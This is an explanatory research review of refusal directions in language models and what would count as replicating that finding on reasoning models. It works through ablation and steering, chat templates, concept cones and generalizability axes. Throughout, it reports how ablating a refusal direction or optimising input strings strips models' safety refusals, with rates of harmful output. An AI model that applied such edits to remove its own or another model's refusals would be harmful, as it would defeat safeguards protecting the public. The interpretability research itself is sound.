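# What counts as replicating a representation-level safety finding on a new class of language model

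## Activation directions, chat templates and reasoning models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To pick each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Most safety research judges a model by its text, for example by whether it refuses a dangerous request or lies. A smaller body of work looks for the pattern in the activations that such behaviour depends on. A representation-level safety finding is a claim about such a pattern. The best-known example comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depends on one direction in activation space.

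Those chat models begin their answer at once, whereas reasoning models first write a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long. Checking an old finding on a reasoning model requires knowing what a direction is, how researchers compute and remove one, and where in the text they take their measurements.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers. Each token starts out as a vector of fixed length, typically a few thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Arditi and colleagues write the two steps inside a layer like this, with xᵢ for the vector at token position i:

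x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

next xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The first step, attention, brings in information from position i and the positions before it. The second step, a small feed-forward network (the MLP), uses only the vector at position i. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes the stream the natural place to look for a pattern that steers behaviour. The vector at a given position cannot depend on later tokens.

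### Concepts as directions

Most of this research takes the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a fixed vector, and an activation's projection on that vector measures how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction. An activation that projects strongly onto it comes from an input that is largely about the bridge.

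Such a direction need not line up with any one of the vector's coordinates, because no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Researchers therefore need a method to find it. The same review describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a universal law. So researchers need to test whether a new kind of model has a refusal direction, even if every chat model so far has had one.

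The usual method of finding a direction is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and average within each set. With μ for the harmful average and ν for the harmless one, the direction is

r = μ − ν

The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector u, which has the same orientation. When the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, r is the refusal direction.

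Two operations use it. Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation x lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

Activation addition, or steering, pushes the activation along the direction:

x′ = x + r

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the second operation as x + αu, where the experimenter chooses the strength α. When α equals the length of r, this is the same as the first version.

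A residual stream with two numbers instead of several thousand can illustrate all three. Suppose harmful prompts A and B produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and harmless prompts C and D produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8).

| Prompt | Activation x | Component along u | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | (4, 7) | 8.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
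| B (harmful) | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| C (harmless) | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| D (harmless) | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |

For prompt A, the component is 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8.0, and ablation subtracts 8.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4). After ablation, A coincides with C and B with D, so harmful prompts can no longer be distinguished from harmless ones by their activations. Adding r to harmless prompt D instead gives (3, 1) + (3, 4) = (6, 5), the same point as harmful prompt B. Real activations do not pair off this exactly, so adding r only moves a harmless prompt closer to the harmful average.

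Subtracting r from A lowers the component from 8.0 to 3.0, an ordinary value for a harmless prompt, whereas ablating the direction sets it to zero, a value that no prompt in the example has. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that ablation removes all the linearly accessible information about the concept without guaranteeing that the new vector lies anywhere meaningful in activation space. The paper reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation. RWKV is a recurrent design, not a transformer, so this is a small example of applying a method to a new model class. Such garbled output is as much evidence against the operation as against the direction.

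Arditi and colleagues add r at every token position, but only at the layer it came from. They ablate it at every token position and every layer, so that the model can never represent the direction.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. In the example, a rule that classifies a prompt as harmful when its component along u exceeds 5.3, halfway between the two averages, is correct for all four prompts. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is harmful, but not whether the model uses it.

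A coordinate can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts without affecting whether the model refuses them. Suppose the later layers of the toy model produce a refusal whenever the first coordinate is above 3.5, and do not use the second coordinate. The model then refuses A and B and answers C and D. A probe on the second coordinate alone, with a cut at 4, still separates harmful from harmless without error, but overwriting that coordinate with any number would not change which prompts the model refuses.

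To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation and check whether the behaviour changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) sets two requirements in its simple model of a linear feature. Projections on the direction must separate the examples by class, and setting the projection to a value typical of the opposite class must have the same effect on the output as changing the feature in the input itself. The second requirement is stricter than the test in many experiments, where some effect in the expected direction is enough.

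Interventions can mislead too. Ablating u in the toy model ends the refusals because it lowers the first coordinate of A to −0.8 and that of B to 1.44, both below the cut. This works because u overlaps with the axis that determines refusal, but u is not that axis and leans more towards the coordinate that has no effect on refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* is suitably careful, and uses steering and ablation to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal without claiming to establish causal mediation.

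### The chat template

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, and a chat template supplies the fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. For Qwen, a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, *Key Concepts* describes a format in which each turn begins with a start marker and a role name, such as "user" or "assistant", and ends with an end marker. After the user's message, the template closes the user's turn and opens one for the assistant, which the model then continues.

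Arditi and colleagues took activations from the end-of-instruction tokens, which are the template tokens between the user's message and the first generated token. These tokens come after the whole request, so attention at each position can draw on all of it. Each position also holds the same token in every prompt, so a difference there between activations for harmful and harmless prompts cannot come from the token itself.

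Chat templates differ between developers. According to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), GLM-4.6V-Flash's template appends the no-thinking instruction to the user's message, while Gemma-4-31B's, with thinking enabled, puts the reasoning setting in the system turn, the block of general instructions that precedes the conversation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no chat template and is released with a prompt encoder instead. A researcher therefore cannot carry the position "the last token of the template" over unchanged from one model family to the next.

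### How a reasoning model's output is laid out

With a reasoning model, the full text has three parts: the prompt, the chain of thought between an opening and a closing thinking marker, and the answer. Evaluators usually split the output at the closing marker. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalises this step as a parser that takes a completed generation and returns the reasoning trace and the extracted answer.

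The chain of thought can be much longer than the prompt and the answer. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and got responses averaging 18,264 tokens with thinking on and 3,580 with thinking off. Mathematics is a demanding case, and a model may think far less about a request it will refuse, but the layout changes however long the chain of thought is. The last token of the prompt is also the last token before the answer in a chat model, whereas in a reasoning model the chain of thought separates these two positions. A researcher who repeats a chat-model experiment on a reasoning model therefore has to choose one.

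Interventions also cover more tokens on a reasoning model. An ablation "at every token position" once covered a prompt and a short reply. On a reasoning model it also covers every thinking token, so it can alter the model's chain of thought as well as its final response.

Qwen3, a generation of Qwen models from April 2025, shows the problem unusually clearly because the same weights can run with or without thinking. (The July 2025 releases came as separate thinking and instruction-following models.) The chat template sets the mode. With thinking on, the template only opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes the opening thinking marker itself. With thinking off, the template also inserts an empty thinking block, and the model goes directly to its answer. The developers' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives two reasons for keeping the empty block: it makes the format consistent across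 modes, and it lets developers prevent thinking by adding the block to the prompt. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) compares this template code with that of QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from the same team, and finds that QwQ's template opens the thinking block itself, which forces the model to reason in every conversation.

| Model and mode | End of the prompt | What the model writes first |
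|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking on | Opening of the assistant's turn | Its own opening thinking marker |
| Qwen3, thinking off | Opening of the assistant's turn, then an empty thinking block | The answer |
| QwQ | Opening of the assistant's turn, then an opening thinking marker | The chain of thought |

So three different sequences of template tokens follow the same request, and after each one the model is about to do something different. An activation taken at the end of the prompt reflects that next step as well as the request. If a refusal direction looks different with thinking on than with thinking off, some of the difference may come from the template.

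*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared the two versions of a Qwen3 prompt and confirmed that they are identical, token for token, except for the empty block at the end. Because activations at one position can't depend on later tokens, they must also be the same in both modes, apart from rounding error, up to the opening of the assistant's turn. A probe at any of these positions will therefore give the same result in both modes, so the agreement is not evidence that a finding carries over from one mode to the other.

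Senthil Kumar tested Qwen3 on 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a ban on commas. Turning thinking on lowered the pass rate by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, depending on model size, but between 10% and 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. To study those changes, Senthil Kumar copied activations from a run in one mode into a run in the other and counted how often this restored the passing result. For one class of instructions it did so in 32–58% of cases. But the copying covered only positions up to the end of the shorter prompt, where both runs should have the same activations, so it should have had no effect. The rates are also nearly identical whichever part of the layer was replaced, which also suggests that they measure something other than the effect of the copied activations. The behavioural result still stands that the same weights and the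 same request can give a different outcome in the other mode.

Thinking can also be switched off in Qwen3 with a written flag in the user or system message. The flag changes the text earlier in the prompt, so the fixed point moves or disappears. Two studies that both report "thinking off" may therefore have given the model different tokens.

The chain of thought is text, so an experimenter can cut or replace it. Qwen's developers do this in ordinary use. When the thinking reaches a length the user has set, they stop it and insert a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. The model then answers from the reasoning it has so far. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says they did not explicitly train the model to do this.

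### Two routes to a reasoning model

Developers create a distilled reasoning model by fine-tuning a smaller model to reproduce chains of thought and answers collected from a stronger one. In the standard recipe that Hariri and colleagues describe, the smaller model is not itself trained with reinforcement learning.

A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning writes its own attempts at problems, and the training makes rewarded attempts more likely, such as those that reach the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Many such models first learn by imitation, but rewarding outcomes then changes the reasoning they produce.

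The Qwen3 team trained its largest models with reinforcement learning and distilled most of the smaller ones from them. A result on "a reasoning model" can therefore come from either kind of model, with thinking on or off, and from an activation before or after the chain of thought. The original refusal experiments involved none of these choices. When researchers test a finding from chat models on reasoning models, what result would count as the same finding?

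## The refusal-direction experiment and its separate claims

What counts as replication depends on what the original finding was. "Refusal is mediated by a single direction" combines several claims, and Arditi and colleagues tested some more thoroughly than others. Some of these claims can hold in a new model while others fail, so it matters which experiment supports which claim.

### Models and prompts

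The experiments covered 13 open chat models.

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning |
| Gemma IT | Google | 2, 7 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-2 Chat | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-3 Instruct | Meta | 8, 70 | Preference optimisation |

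Fine-tuning here means training on example answers, and preference optimisation means training on comparisons between better and worse answers. Arditi and colleagues count five model families, but Llama-2 and Llama-3 share a lineage, so a stricter count gives four.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computes each model's direction from 128 harmful instructions, taken from three public collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. It uses another 32 of each kind to choose between candidate directions, and excludes all of these prompts from the later tests.

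The models refused nearly all harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. The two averages therefore differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse, and the subtraction can't separate the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this. They use "refusal direction" as a name for what the vector does, and allow that it could represent harm or danger instead. (Later studies read harmfulness and refusal at different tokens.)

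### Choosing one direction from many

Each combination of a layer and an end-of-instruction token gives a difference in means. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it has 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues scored all the candidates on held-out prompts and kept one per model.

Generating full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they used a shortcut. A given model tends to begin its refusals in the same way. Llama-3, for instance, usually starts with "I cannot", so the first token is "I". Let P be the total probability that the model gives to its typical refusal openings as the first generated token. The refusal score is the log-odds of P:

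refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

A score of 0 means even odds. P = 0.99 gives about 4.6 and P = 0.01 gives about −4.6. The selection then went as follows:

1. Ablate the candidate, run the harmful prompts and average the refusal score. A low average means that ablation removes the tendency to refuse.
2. Add the candidate to the activations, run the harmless prompts and average the refusal score. Discard the candidate unless this average is above 0, since a refusal direction should be able to cause refusals.
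3. Ablate the candidate, run the harmless prompts and compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified model. The measure is the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each token in the two versions. It is zero when the versions agree exactly. Discard the candidate unless the average is below 0.1.
4. Discard candidates from the last fifth of the layers. So close to the output, a direction may simply encode the word "I", and removing it would block the wording of a refusal without affecting what led to it.
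5. Of the candidates that remain, take the one with the lowest average in step 1.

The 13 selected directions passed step 2 by very different margins. The direction for Llama-3 8B scored highest, at 7.7, and the one for Llama-3 70B scored lowest, at 0.13, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%. Nine of the 13 directions came from the last template token and four from an earlier one. Their layers ranged from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. A replication that fixes the layer and token in advance therefore runs a weaker search than the original.

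Even the full search can come close to missing a refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, applied the rule to Qwen 2.5 7B, a later chat model, and only one candidate passed. With a slightly tighter threshold, the rule might have returned nothing, although their own method found working directions in the same model. If no candidate passes, a refusal direction may therefore still exist, because the result depends on which candidates were tested and which thresholds were used.

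A more basic problem with reasoning models is that the refusal score depends on the first generated token, which in these models is a thinking marker or the start of the chain of thought. Anyone who reuses the rule has to choose a replacement for this score.

### Removing and adding the direction

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of misuse. Each model generated up to 512 tokens per response, always using the most probable next token. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to check whether the content was unsafe. They needed both measures because a response can avoid every stock phrase and still contain nothing harmful.

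The unmodified models refused nearly everything, and ablating the direction made refusals much rarer. For Llama-3 8B, the share of responses that were refusals fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the classifier considered safe fell from 97% to 15%. After ablation, about one response in seven was therefore neither a refusal nor harmful. The ablated model could still repeat a refusal sentence word for word when asked to, which suggests that ablation had not merely blocked the phrases.

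For the opposite test, they added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models refused these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, they also ablated the direction and then added it back, which restored the refusals.

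Two smaller experiments study the direction without editing the activations. The first used a string of odd-looking tokens that makes a model comply when added after a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, this string lowered the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. This is useful evidence because the change came through the input, but it covers only one model and one string. The second experiment compared four chat models with their base versions, which have had no chat or safety training and do not refuse by default. The direction from the chat model also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. Safety training therefore seems to use a direction that already exists, which fits the suspicion that the direction represents something like harm.

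The evidence that ablation ends refusal is weaker for Llama-2 than the main test suggests. That test used no system prompt. Arditi and colleagues also ran 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. The ablated Llama-2 7B produced the harmful content for 79.9% of requests without the system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed (74.8% without and 79.2% with).

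Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content and Qwen's does not. This difference does not explain the gap, because Qwen 7B's rate was still 75.5% with the Llama-2 prompt. Llama-2 evidently has some other way of declining that survives the ablation and that a written instruction can trigger. A replication that reports a single refusal rate under a single system prompt would miss this.

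### What ablation costs

To measure side effects, Arditi and colleagues compared each model with a version whose weights they edited to have exactly the same effect as ablation. The table shows the percentage-point change in benchmark score for the largest model of each family and for Qwen 7B, the clearest exception.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (science questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
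|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | +0.3 | −6.3 | −3.7 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, the average loss was under one point. TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Part of the explanation is that TruthfulQA contains questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which a model that no longer refuses may answer differently. But Wollschläger and colleagues optimised their directions to leave harmless answers unchanged, and this reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average with about the same effect on refusals. Some of the loss therefore came from the imprecision of the difference-in-means direction.

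Subtracting the direction stops refusals about as well as ablating it, but does more damage to the model's other behavior. On Llama-3 8B's own normal answers, the prediction loss (higher means that the model gives these answers less probability) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. This is because subtraction can move activations further from the values that normally occur in the model. In the toy example from the previous section, harmless prompt C has a component of 3.0 along the direction. Ablation moves it to 0, whereas subtracting the whole difference in means moves it to −2.0.

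All these benchmarks involve short outputs. A reasoning model would generate thousands of tokens with the ablation in place, and small errors might add up. The capability result for chat models doesn't show whether this happens.

### The claims one at a time

| Claim | Evidence from chat models | What would count against it in a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal can be read linearly | Activations align with the direction on harmful prompts and much less on harmless ones | A linear probe fails on new prompts, or it follows topic and wording and is wrong about harmful prompts that the model answers |
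| Removing the direction stops refusal | Refusals become rare on JailbreakBench | The ablated model still refuses, in fluent text |
| Adding the direction causes refusal | Models refuse harmless Alpaca instructions | Harmless prompts still get answers at every strength that leaves the text fluent, or a random vector of equal length causes as many refusals |
| One dimension is enough | Ablating one vector has this effect | Refusals survive the best single ablation but end when several directions are ablated together |
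| Capabilities barely suffer | Under one point of average loss outside TruthfulQA | Benchmark scores fall clearly, or the text becomes garbled |
| All this holds across families | 13 models | One family fails after an equally careful search |

The claim about removing a signal can be true without the claim about adding it, and vice versa. If a model refuses only when two signals are both present, removing either one stops the refusals, but adding one alone causes none. If either signal is sufficient by itself, adding one causes refusals, but removing one doesn't stop them because the other remains. Ablation alone therefore can't show whether a model needs both signals or has only one.

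The claim about reading is the weakest of the six, since a model can carry the information without using it. It is also the easiest to confirm in a new model. Garbled output is weak evidence about whether removal stops refusal, because a model that produces nonsense is neither refusing nor complying.

Arditi and colleagues make modest claims about generality. They describe their work as an existence proof, say their extraction method is probably not optimal, and warn that the result may not hold for untested models.

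### Many directions pass the tests

One dimension is enough to control refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that there is more than one such dimension. Instead of subtracting averages, they began with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains neural networks, until adding it produced refusals and ablating it removed them without changing answers to harmless requests. They did this in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

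They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other and form all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

These vectors fill a cone. For N = 2, it is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. If every direction in the cone passes the tests for a refusal direction, Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone. They drew 256 directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time and found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models. Cones with more dimensions had more directions that worked poorly, and this began at fewer dimensions in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions worked significantly worse once the cone had more than four dimensions.

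The original claim holds despite the cones, because ablating a single direction is still enough to suppress refusal. But the cones change what researchers can conclude from geometry in a replication. If a reasoning model's refusal direction differs from its chat counterpart's, both directions may lie in the same cone.

It is harder to tell whether a cone contains several mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still interact. Ablating one that was perpendicular to the difference in means weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They found several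 directions independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each worked better than a random vector, though those found later worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference in means alone. They conclude that multiple independent mechanisms produce refusal.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates is above 8. Harmful prompts are at (5, 5) and harmless ones at (1, 5), so the difference in means is (4, 0) and lies entirely along the first coordinate.

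| Change to the activations | Sum for harmful prompts | Sum for harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (refuses) | 6 (answers) |
| Set the second coordinate to 0 | 5 (answers) | 1 (answers) |
| Add 4 to the second coordinate | 14 (refuses) | 10 (refuses) |

The second coordinate passes every test for a refusal direction, and changing it does not affect the first. But it has the same value for every prompt, so it carries no information about harm, and refusal still depends on one number. An independent direction in a real model could be like this. Wollschläger and colleagues found input strings that suppress one of their independent directions and break the refusal in 36% of cases, so inputs can change it. They optimised the strings to do this, so the result does not show whether ordinary prompts ever change it.

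### Eleven kinds of refusal

The prompts in the original experiment were all harmful, but models also decline other requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven categories concern content, such as hate speech, crime and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The other four cover requests that the model can't properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities it lacks or treat it as human.

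The directions differ a good deal between categories. In Gemma, cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and crime were close, at 0.92, while incomplete requests and harmless prompts that sound dangerous were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.97. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting a shared average makes directions more alike, so the real differences between these ten may be larger.

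To test the effect of adding the directions, Joad and colleagues used a test set on which each unmodified model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. With any of the 11 directions added at full strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of both. They conclude that all the directions work like a single control that makes refusal more or less likely whatever the request, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model words its refusal. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its nature or limits as an AI in every refusal.

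This reply preserves a version of the single-direction claim, but testing at full strength makes that version look better supported than it is, because the directions have little room to differ when a model refuses almost everything. At 30% of that strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of the harmless prompts, depending on the direction. The incomplete-request direction had no real effect on Qwen even at full strength (50% of harmful and 47% of harmless prompts refused). The link between direction and wording was looser in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

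The ablation results fit the idea of a single control much less well. In Gemma, ablating the crime direction ended 14% of refusals across the mixed test set, and none of the other ten directions ended more than 4%. Joad and colleagues report that ablating a direction derived from prompts of all categories ended 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. They infer from this contrast that the categories share a common core.

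Their appendix makes the contrast less convincing. The three figures match the best results among several ways of choosing the prompts. The 87% for Qwen came from a direction based on one benchmark, WildGuardMix, while directions from evenly mixed prompts averaged 35% over five random draws and ranged from 17% to 64%. In Gemma, ablating one direction from WildGuardMix ended 2% of refusals, and ablating another from the same benchmark ended 76%. The choice of a few dozen prompts can therefore determine whether ablation appears to work at all, even with the same model and method. A failed ablation on a reasoning model with one set of prompts is weak evidence that the finding does not carry over.

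Sparse autoencoders provide better support for a common core. These networks break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same in all 11 categories. The shared harmless prompts probably account for some of this overlap.

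Ablating a direction derived from safety prompts in Gemma reduced refusal rates in the seven content categories to between 0% and 15%. In the four categories of requests that the model can't properly fulfil, it still refused 34% to 45%. One dimension may be enough for refusing harmful requests but not for every way a model declines.

Other studies from 2026 also find differences between kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety in six models. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refused prompt were less alike than those for matched control prompts. The opposite result would be more likely if both kinds of refusal ended in a common state.

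*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations on wrongly refused harmless prompts spread over more dimensions than activations on refused harmful prompts. The wider spread may reflect more varied prompts, and it does not show how many of those dimensions affect behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing that by steering with several directions at once. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, even five dimensions did not fully capture refusal outside the safety setting.

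## When two models share a finding

A refusal direction is a list of numbers, and one model's list has no meaning in another model. The lists may also differ in length. Llama-3 8B has 4,096 numbers at each token position, and Llama-3 70B has 8,192. Even when the lengths match, the coordinates don't correspond, because each model's training starts from different random values and nothing in training ties a concept to a particular coordinate.

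Directly comparing two models' refusal directions can be misleading, as the toy model from the first section shows. Its refusal direction is (3, 4). A second model rotates every activation by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (b, −a), and has its weights adjusted to match. The two models respond identically to every prompt, and ablating each model's refusal direction ends refusals in both. But the second model's refusal direction is (4, −3), and since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, its cosine similarity with the original direction is 0, as low as for two unrelated vectors.

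Models with a common ancestor are an exception. When developers train a chat model further to make a reasoning model, the new model starts with the chat model's weights, and so with its coordinates. For the same reason, Arditi and colleagues could use a chat model's direction on its base version. Even between related models, a low cosine similarity between refusal directions would be only weak evidence that the models don't share a finding, because many different directions in one model can control refusal.

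Between unrelated models, a researcher can reuse the procedure for finding a direction and test whether the direction has the same function, for example whether removing it stops refusals. They can also compare structure that stays the same when the coordinates are rotated, such as how many dimensions are enough or the angle between the directions for hate speech and crime. Finding a direction with the same procedure proves little by itself, because a difference in means gives some vector for almost any two sets of prompts.

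### Samples and populations of models

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares the problem to sampling in cognitive science, where researchers study some people to learn about a population. Interpretability researchers study particular models and usually hope to learn about models in general, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. Released models are not a random sample of possible models, because developers build them for their own commercial or research purposes.

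Trott defines a model instance as a combination of architecture, initial parameters and training dataset, and a difference in any of these can change the model's internal mechanisms. The 13 models in the refusal experiment were all chat models that begin their answer immediately, so no statistical argument can extend the finding to reasoning models. Extrapolating requires reasons to think that the two classes are alike in whatever produces refusal. The obvious place for them to differ is the training after pretraining, which Trott's definition does not separate from the rest of the data.

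A few hundred prompts are enough to look for a refusal direction in each new model, so one could argue that generalizing is unnecessary. Trott considers this objection for automated interpretability as a whole and replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for how the results agree and differ.

### Five axes of correspondence

Trott proposes five axes along which two models could share a mechanism, and illustrates them with attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each bring in information from other tokens. The last column of the table applies the axes to refusal.

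| Axis | What the models have in common | A matching claim about refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job, wherever they are | Ablating one direction ends refusals in both models |
| Positional | The same absolute or relative location | The best direction comes from the middle layers, at the last template token |
| Developmental | The same timing during training | The direction separates harmful from harmless prompts before safety training begins |
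| Relational | The same interactions with other components | A signal for harm feeds the signal for refusal |
| Configurational | The same geometric arrangement | The directions for hate speech and crime nearly coincide |

Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum requirement, and probably the only strictly necessary axis. Agreement on the other axes makes it more plausible that two mechanisms are the same, and disagreement can also be informative. For example, two models might both stop refusing when the refusal direction is ablated, even though that direction forms at different stages of their training.

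For refusal, finding the direction at a similar depth in two models would be weak evidence that they share the finding. The selected layers in the original 13 models ranged from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model, so a new model's layer could easily fall in that range by chance. A refusal direction is also extracted at a particular token position, and the original result doesn't determine whether a match in a reasoning model should come from the end of the prompt or from just before the answer.

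Testing the developmental axis properly requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and most developers don't release them. Researchers can often compare the base, chat and reasoning versions of a model instead. Arditi and colleagues did part of this when they tested base models.

The relational axis may matter most for reasoning models. If a chat model has a harm signal followed by a refusal signal, both occur before it produces any text. A reasoning model could have the same two signals with a chain of thought between them. The functional result might then be similar even though the connection between the signals had changed completely.

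Some configurational claims, such as Trott's example that heads with a given function occupy the same region of weight space, are hard to interpret when the models have unrelated coordinates. Claims about angles avoid this problem because they don't depend on shared coordinates.

Trott also suggests that the mechanisms most likely to recur are those that do something concrete with tokens that helps a model predict text. Induction heads are the standard example. When a token has appeared earlier in the text, they help the model predict whatever followed it last time. Refusal is a poor candidate by this standard, because it is a human category and developers train it in deliberately, each with their own methods. But safety training seems to build on a distinction between harmful and harmless text that models learn in pretraining, and that distinction might be as widespread as induction heads.

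### Timing and position in the Pythia models

To try out the framework, Trott looked for one simple mechanism in models that differ as little as possible. The models came from Pythia, a set of small open models whose developers released checkpoints and repeated the training from different random starting points, or seeds. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints.

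The mechanism was the 1-back head, an attention head that attends mostly to the token just before the current one. If A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that a head directs from token i to the previous token, its score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)]

A head with R = 1 attends to nothing else. Trott computed R for every head on sentences from ten English stories and tracked each model's highest value through training.

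The timing was very consistent. Strong 1-back attention appeared around step 1,000 of training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed it slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The position of the heads responsible was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and relative depth was only loosely similar across model sizes.

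The developmental result is probably weaker than it looks. Trott reports average correlations of 0.99 between training curves for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes, but any two curves that start near zero and rise at some point in training will correlate strongly. The curves' common onset is better evidence. Trott also identified the heads by where they attend, without testing what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study does not establish that the heads serve the same function across models.

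The positional result is the useful one for refusal. If a mechanism this simple can move to another layer when only the random seed changes, then a study that reuses a chat model's layer in a reasoning model is a poor test, because a failure could mean only that the mechanism is in a different layer.

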